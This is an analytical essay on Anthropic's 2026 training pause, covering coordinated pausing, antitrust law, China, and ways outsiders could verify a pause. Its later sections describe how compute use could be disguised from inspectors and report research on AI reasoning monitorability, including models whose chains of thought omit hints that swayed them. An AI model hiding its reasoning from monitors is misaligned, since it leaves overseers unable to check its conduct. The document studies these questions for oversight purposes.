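The most serious charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear for this purpose. According to Tech Trenches, capture could work through the cost of government tests, embedded evaluators and waiting periods. A company that has just raised $81bn can easily afford them, but a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would have to meet the same requirements with far less money.

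According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the debate over AI rules is public and people are wary of the industry. That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic had privately promoted a draft bill in Congress before it leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. It would have let the federal government ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the wording on state law, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to set stricter rules.

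The leaked bill looks more like an attempt to limit regulation of Anthropic than an attempt to shut out competitors. It is a good reason to judge the company's legislative proposals by their text instead of its essays. But regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the pause, because Anthropic gives competitors time to catch up when it postpones its own training run. The pause could help Anthropic's lobbying by making its leaders seem sincere, but if the company lost a large part of its lead, it would be giving up a lot for an uncertain gain in influence.

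### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day Amodei published his essay, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches' blogger concludes that investors did not treat the six-week delay as a cost. The price rise alone may not show that, or that investors approved of the delay.

This has several problems. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus since October, so the essay told them little that was new apart from the dates and Amodei's reasons. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. Other traders may have bought earlier in the day in anticipation. Investors may also have bought shares because of rumours over the weekend, which Anthropic had not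 confirmed, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

The shares were also very new and their price was unstable. They opened on 19 November at about $111, 34% above the offer price of $83, and fell about 17% before the essay appeared. Even after the rise on 30 November, they were below their opening price.

Anthropic's shares might have risen further without the delay, or investors might have welcomed the delay because it lowered the risk of an accident or a stolen model. One day's price is not enough to tell which. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies after several unexpected pauses, on days with no other important news. Anthropic has not been publicly traded long enough for anyone to run that test.

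## How rivals could pause together

A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead, so advocates of a pause have long looked for ways to get rivals to pause together. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. All would resume only after studying the capability and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

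Alaga and Schuett described four ways rivals could pause together: developers might pause under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire one auditor to test everyone's models, or be required to pause by law. They warned that competition law could be an obstacle. The 2026 proposals use much the same methods and have met the same obstacle.

### "We stop if the others stop"

In a conditional pledge, a developer promises to pause if named rivals do the same. The developer specifies what it would pause and for how long. Nobody has to pause until all of those rivals have signed.

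A conditional pledge makes agreeing much less risky. In the worked example, a developer loses $0.5bn if it pauses for six weeks while its rival continues. If it has signed only a conditional pledge, it loses nothing if the rival refuses to sign, and gains $1bn if the rival signs and pauses too. The rival also has a reason to sign, because refusing would lose it the benefit of a joint pause. Either company could still sign and cheat, so the pledge is worth little unless each can check what the other is doing.

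The temptation to cheat may be weaker than that example suggests. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could each build superintelligent AI. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the other country to rush, you have good reason to do the same. But if it holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth the added risk.

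If each rival wants to pause as long as the others do, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. A pledge to pause if the others do suits this situation well, because the rivals mainly need reassurance that they won't be pausing alone. But Carlsmith points out that a rival who does not believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever the others do.

If a pledge to pause requires every developer to sign, a single refusal voids it. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is about 33%. The developers could let the pledge take effect once four had signed, but those four would then lose ground to the fifth. They might accept this if the fifth was far behind, and add a clause ending the pause if it caught up.

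A company that expects a rival to refuse can make a conditional pledge to pause without meaning it. The pledge is more convincing if, before anyone else signs, the company names the training runs it would stop and lets outsiders prepare to check them.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued after the Hugging Face attack that the situation was dangerous enough for a company to stop without waiting for rivals, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. Zvi did not yet agree, but was much less confident in that view than two weeks earlier.

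### The proposals of June and July

In its 4 June report *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic proposed a way for leading developers to slow or pause training together. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic wanted companies in several countries to act under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic said a pause by one company would accomplish much less. Its policy institute planned to invite officials, scientists, campaigners and competitors to discuss how a joint pause might work.

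Anthropic asked for the option to pause but did not make a conditional pledge to do so. The Fudan analysts complain that it offered only a vague willingness to take part. They also see its release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the call, as inconsistent with that call. The release broke no promise, because nobody else had agreed to stop, but it shows how little the proposal constrained Anthropic.

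The 1,171 signatories of the July employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They argue that companies and countries may need more time but are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to pause, and they do not propose a date, a limit or a capability that should trigger a slowdown.

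The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, so the idea had senior support even at companies that did not endorse the letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Dean Ball, who also signed, said most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

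Senator Bernie Sanders read the letter as a call for a "pause button", and in August he told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause AI development now. Zvi reports that Sanders quoted promises by their companies to halt work if their models became too dangerous to manage, which Anthropic made in 2023 and Meta and OpenAI made in 2025. Those promises applied whatever rivals did. As written, this makes them stronger than a pledge to pause only if rivals do, but a company has more reason to abandon them in a close race. Anthropic had already dropped its promise in February.

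### Amodei's September plan

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with China.

The second step comes closest to a joint pause. It could take the form of a series of capability checkpoints, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer trained it further. The companies might also limit the computing power they used for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

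Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei, but Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says they endorsed "variations" of his plan. Companies can all favour a slower pace without agreeing on what to stop. Altman's most concrete commitment was to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI, which would not slow development by itself.

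Zuckerberg did not join them. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will never buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about faults that customers notice and suffer from, but it is weaker for an accident that mostly harms other people, such as the owners of a system that an AI agent breaks into.

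Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is another long-standing critic. He said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Developers could agree to a pause without him, but a treaty enforced by tracking chips would probably need Nvidia's help. Zuckerberg's refusal is a more immediate problem because Meta trains frontier models, so a pledge that required every frontier developer to sign would fail without Meta.

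### The White House's answer

If a company did not sign an agreement to pause, the US government could still require every company to slow down, but the Trump administration has refused to do so. Days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). After the essay, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

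Bessent's objection applies to an American pause without China, so the United States could still offer to pause if China does too. The offer would test his prediction about China, and the United States would risk little by making it, because it would have no obligation to stop if China refused.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei welcomed it for recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

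These measures might help outsiders learn what the companies are doing, but they do not limit how fast anyone develops AI, which is probably why Meta and Nvidia could sign. The Associated Press also reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

A company can slow its own work whenever it likes, but agreeing with rivals to slow down may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court might treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, like a deal between factories to make fewer goods.

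The outcome of an antitrust challenge to a pause would depend heavily on which of two tests the court used. Under the rule of reason, judges weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement without examining their actual effects. Holland & Knight warns that if a court classified a pause as a "naked" restriction, one with no purpose except to limit output, a safety justification would probably not save it.

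In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the society could not defend its ban on price competition among members by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. The society had claimed that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. A developer that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

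Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies' own statements have put them in a difficult position, and that they should have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence of it.

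Holland & Knight expect a court to be more lenient with companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timelines. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives such joint research some protection. The Act would be much less useful to companies that wanted to stop each other's separate research, which is the main purpose of a joint pause.

A conditional pledge is commercially safer than an unconditional one, but it makes the legal problem worse. Two companies that independently decide to pause have not made an agreement, but if one promises to pause when its rival does and the rival accepts, a court could find that they have.

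Even a joint safety standard can be illegal. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1bn after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed to do no more than the law required. AI companies could reduce this risk by agreeing on a minimum level of safety that each was free to exceed.

The September endorsements have led to a lawsuit. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs accept the need for AI to slow down but object to private companies arranging it themselves. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July employees' letter. The letter is weak evidence of an agreement, since it calls for government action and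 does not commit any company to slow down.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI asked members of Congress whether competition law would allow an industry-wide slowdown, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale*. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need an antitrust waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that these talks had been going on for several weeks.

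The two positions are compatible if the talks are about safety methods and not the speed of development, which is roughly how Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes them. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

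Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, and accused the companies of seeking barriers against challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among the leading companies could also protect their lead. An agreement that limited only the strongest models, though, would give smaller companies time to catch up.

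The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of unnamed competition experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition, and another preferred direct regulation of AI. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the experts' answers do not simply favour the large AI companies.

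There are several ways to reduce the legal risk, and they differ in how much of a pause they would cover.

| Route | What it would allow | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department guidance letter | A specific plan that officials do not intend to challenge | It does not stop private lawsuits |
| Bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff | Sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese theft | It does not cover a joint slowdown |
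| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A safety consortium with rules for coordinated delays | It needs the administration's support |
| Broad exemption from Congress | A slowdown that the companies design themselves | It could protect a cartel |
| Law imposing the same limits on everyone | A pause without any agreement between rivals | Congress has to pass it |

Asianet Newsable reported in September that Congress had added the Banks–Schiff bill to an annual defence bill. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Zvi, prefers the Defense Production Act because he expects AI to begin automating its own development very soon. The Act is already law, so the companies could use it without waiting for Congress, but only if the administration, which opposes a slowdown, changed its mind.

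### Amodei's route through the law

In November, Amodei asked for legislation based on five principles, listed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Four are risk assessments, embedded evaluators, waiting periods and capability thresholds. The fifth is mandatory testing and auditing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and officials would be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

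Capability thresholds could produce a joint pause without a pledge. Suppose the leading developer reaches a threshold and stops because its safeguards are not ready. A rival two months behind can catch up but must then meet the same standard. The leader may lose its lead, but an American rival cannot overtake it without finishing the safety work first.

A law of this kind would also remove the problem of one company refusing to sign. Meta would have to comply whether or not Zuckerberg agreed, and the companies would not need an agreement with each other. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private companies cannot solve themselves.

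Amodei would let states set stricter rules and would keep existing liability rules, so a company that obeyed the law but failed to take reasonable care could still have to pay for the harm it caused. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that risk assessments and tests would have much force. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own, and he fears that companies would treat federal reports the same way.

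OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before release. These overlap with Amodei's principles on risk assessment and testing. Lehane named two bipartisan proposals that OpenAI supports, one in each chamber, and said it would back "whatever we can get through". That flexibility may help a bill to pass, but it leaves unclear whether OpenAI would fight for the provisions that slow development.

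Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Amodei published his principles as Anthropic prepared for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. A Democratic Congress may improve the prospects for regulation, but Trump could still veto a bill. Even a law passed quickly would probably come too late to coordinate a pause in the next few months.

### Whether China would join

American law can stop American companies from overtaking each other, but it doesn't bind Chinese developers. In September, Amodei proposed four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. He still opposes a general stop and wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Restricting chips would lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time to slow down, but it would also give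 Beijing a reason to see a slowdown as part of an effort to hold China back.

Chinese state media took that view. China Daily called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

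A columnist for The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that helps show when a conditional pledge could work. In one of its four outcomes, both countries would rather pause but fear being the only one to do so, so a pledge that each could verify would help. In another, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. In the model, this second situation ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing may do more for a joint pause than tightening export controls.

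Lifland's plan to pause first and then negotiate would be a stronger signal to China than a purely conditional pledge, which requires no sacrifice and so proves little. But it would also use up some of the American lead, and China would have less reason to make concessions if it had already obtained the American pause without giving anything in return. Lifland's fallback of resuming training if negotiations fail would keep some pressure on China, as long as China believed the US would follow through.

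*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the limits. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing safe AI. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risks, which could take far longer than a few months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

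The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two governments planned their next exchange by November. The incident channel could help each government learn about accidents in the other country, but it does not require either to slow down.

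## How outsiders could check that a pause is real

A company that has promised to pause if its rivals do needs to know whether they have stopped. To check a postponed training run, an outsider would have to establish that the developer had planned it for a certain date, did not start it then, did not use the freed computing power for equivalent work, and met its condition for resuming. Good evidence on one point may not help establish the others. For example, an inspector might confirm that no large run started in November, but the developer might never have planned one, or might have used the same chips for reinforcement learning that made its existing models as capable as the postponed run would have.

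Anthropic's six-week delay does poorly on this test so far. There is no public record of the original date. Anthropic now has outside evaluators in its offices who might well see pretraining start, so Tech Trenches is too pessimistic in predicting that nobody outside the company will. But the evaluators can't check the condition for resuming, which is essentially that Anthropic is "satisfied" with its progress. Anthropic also openly continued its smaller-scale research, and the evaluators could judge whether the company did equivalent work only if it first set a limit on that research.

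The missing date would be the easiest problem to fix next time. A developer could give an evaluator its training schedule in advance, or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a word. When the developer later released the schedule, outsiders could recompute the hash and confirm that the schedule hadn't changed. A dishonest developer could still write down a date it never expected to meet, so an evaluator should also look for real preparation, such as reserved chips and finished training data.

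### Statements to investors

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence that the company postponed something. Investors can sue a company over an important false statement in its prospectus, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. But the wording is loose, the prospectus gives no original date, and outsiders can't tell from it what the chips were used for instead.

Tech Trenches contrasts this disclosure with Amodei's later essay for the public, but the essay carries legal risk too. Anthropic's shares were already trading when he published it, so a knowingly false statement about something important to investors could be securities fraud. This makes it unlikely that he invented the November date. The date may still have been optimistic, because it would be hard to prove in court that a schedule was never realistic.

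### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company's safety practices work as described, and checking a pause would fit that job. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest.

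OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with pilots by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. thezvi quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
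|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with office space, company hardware and internal systems, but not model architecture or customer data | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Six staff for four months, with agreed models and pre-approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
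| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR is the best placed of these to check Anthropic's pause. In a separate project from 12 August to 29 October, it studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, with access to data on training and computing power, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The project was therefore still under way when Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October. It was not meant to confirm a pause, but METR's researchers may have seen the original schedule.

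This kind of access is better than what evaluators had a year earlier. For a 2025 review, METR relied on interviews with key employees, written answers and internal documents that Anthropic shared. A company that wanted to mislead reviewers could choose which documents to share, but it would have a harder time fooling evaluators who can search its internal systems themselves.

They can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version Anthropic considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models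 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator could likewise compare a company's pause announcement with its internal planning documents.

The public would probably have to take the evaluator's word for the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could worsen the risks by helping others speed up.

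That is a reasonable defence of redacting training methods, but a weak reason to hide whether a run has started. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR published the months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, identified only by codenames. METR could publish the planned and actual start of the next run in the same way. The records behind those dates might stay private, since Anthropic names "compute or training information" as commercially sensitive. Still, a statement that no run started leaves much less room for interpretation than an estimate of how fast research is accelerating.

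### Access short of an employee's

OpenAI's pilots are less suited to checking a pause. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might deter employees from reporting a secret training run.

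thezvi objects that none of the four pilots covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which would include a pause. Transluce could not even publish results on an unreleased model that OpenAI had secretly resumed training. METR's pilot comes closest, because it will examine saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest RL run. Their dates would probably show when training advanced and when it stopped.

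Developers restrict access mainly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for that reason or because of security risks, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. CNA reports that this overlap has led to disputes, and that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

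Companies reasonably fear leaks, but they can control where evaluators work and what they take home. The pilot review that found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards took place between 21 July and 11 August, and METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They were there during at least part of OpenAI's two-week RL pause and could have checked it if that had been their task.

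Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a company may prefer one it expects to be lenient. Rivals relying on each other to pause should want a stronger check than this. A joint pause would be more credible if all participants approved each evaluator and gave every evaluator the same questions to answer.

### Records of computing use

A developer's scheduling logs are the most direct evidence of how it used its chips, because they list each job, its length and the number of chips it used. An evaluator can add up the chip-hours in the logs and compare the total with the chip-hours available. For example, a developer with 200,000 chips has about 202 million chip-hours available during a six-week pause. If the logs account for only 80% of that, the missing 40 million chip-hours would be enough to run 40,000 chips for the whole pause.

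Even complete logs may not show what a job was for. A developer could label a job as customer service when it was generating training data. An evaluator could test the labels by choosing chips at random times and checking what each was doing. If a hidden training run used 20% of the chips, 20 such checks would have about a 99% chance of hitting it. If hidden experiments used only 0.1%, the chance would be about 2%, and the evaluator would need roughly 3,000 checks to raise it to 95%. These figures assume the evaluator would recognise the forbidden work.

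Rival countries may not trust each other's logs. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors could repeat parts of the recorded training to check that it produced the saved weights. Inspectors would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from training a model on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

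*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining several methods so that evading one would not be enough to hide a violation. The methods include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The proposal covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so it would miss many small experiments. Some of the hardware still needs development, so it could not help to verify a pause in early 2027.

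Cloud companies could provide a simpler check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that these companies could record their customers' computing use and help verify it. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so its suppliers know how many chips it has and may know how heavily it uses them. Two of those suppliers, Google and SpaceXAI, also train frontier models. They would have a motive to report cheating, but Anthropic would have good reason not to show them its research plans.

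### Why a large run is hard to hide

In a large pretraining run, many thousands of chips share one calculation and exchange results every few seconds, so they compute and sit idle at the same times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that when tens of thousands of chips start or stop at once, a data centre's power use can change instantly by tens of megawatts.

A training run on 100,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, would need 140 megawatts for perhaps three months. Its power use would dip suddenly when the chips wait for each other, and it would send heavy traffic across the whole network. A thousand experiments on 100 chips each would use the same power, but they would start and stop at different times, so most of the dips would cancel out. Each experiment would need fast connections between only a few racks.

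An electricity supplier or data centre operator might be able to tell from power use that a very large training run was under way, without seeing any code. Power use would not show them which model the run was for, or whether the developer had planned to start it earlier. Satellite images reveal even less, because outsiders can use the buildings and cooling equipment in them to estimate how much power a site could use, but not how the developer uses it.

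RL is harder to recognise, because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks on separate groups of chips, which looks similar to serving customers. A developer could also disguise pretraining by running meaningless calculations during the dips, or by dividing the work between sites that communicate less often. These tricks would be expensive and reduce performance, and more employees would have to know about them.

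A pause in pretraining is the easiest to check from outside, but Lifland expects it to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Caps on computing power for research would achieve more, but evaluators would have to examine thousands of ordinary computing jobs and decide what each was for.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei has not said that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could block capabilities researchers' accounts from the model during the waiting period and let METR inspect the access logs. METR would then have to review only the jobs that Anthropic exempted as safety work.

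### Whistleblowers

Many employees would probably notice if their company secretly began its largest training run. A whistleblower could also provide evidence that power meters can't, such as the original schedule or a message showing that the run was already late. Employees are less likely to expose a small experiment that the company wrongly labelled as safety research, since few would know about it and its purpose might be debatable.

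Employees may stay quiet for fear of being fired. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, and that the firings could discourage others whether or not they were justified.

An employee who reports that a company has secretly ended a voluntary pause may not have legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and secretly ending a pause may be neither. If the company had misled investors about the pause, the employee could instead go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay whistleblowers a share of large penalties.

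### What developers must already report

Three laws require frontier developers to disclose information about safety, but none requires them to announce a pause.

| Law | Main reporting duties | Would it reveal a training run? | Would it reveal a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on newly released models, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Usually only after training | Only if the developer chose to mention it |
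| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and serious incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | Probably not, unless an incident occurred | No |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission of models above a computing threshold | Possibly before it began, but not necessarily to the public | No |

SB 53 might still discourage a developer from falsely claiming to have paused training for safety. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and such a claim could count as one. However, the maximum penalty is $1m per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

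The RAISE Act takes effect the same month Anthropic plans to begin its postponed run. If an AI agent caused a serious incident during that run, Anthropic might have to report it to New York State within 72 hours. Officials could learn from the report that training was under way, but Anthropic would not have to file one without such an incident.

The EU AI Act comes closest to revealing a training run in advance. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will be met. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before a large pretraining run begins.

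If Anthropic sent such a notice before it postponed its run, the Commission may have independent evidence that the run was planned. But the notice only has to show that the model will cross the threshold. It need not include a start date, and the developer has no specific duty to update the notice if it postpones the run.

The risk assessments that Amodei wants at the start of training could fill part of this gap. If a company had to submit a dated assessment to a regulator, officials would know when the run started. To verify a pause, they would also need to know the run's planned start date. Lawmakers could require companies to register each large run weeks in advance, report any change of date, and give an evaluator the computing records for the time in between.

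## What it costs to keep a model's reasoning readable

Evaluators inside a company can learn much more about a model if they can read its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, said they relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra).

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that developers can read their models' reasoning largely because of luck. A standard language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models at the time also struggled to keep information out of that text, even when instructed to.

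*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere, argues that the industry should work together to preserve this accidental readability, which its subtitle calls a "new and fragile opportunity". The paper also acknowledges that little was known about what makes a model monitorable, including which kinds of training make it less so.

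Developers must choose to keep a model's reasoning readable, because they can often make the model cheaper or better in ways that leave less to read. A developer that refuses such changes gives up those gains, while much of the benefit of readable reasoning goes to outsiders, as it does with a pause.

### How much the reasoning reveals

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether models mention the hints that influence them. In a typical test of this kind, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer D. If the model switches to D, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 study, reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time in Anthropic's tests and 74.8% of the time in the study's own tests.

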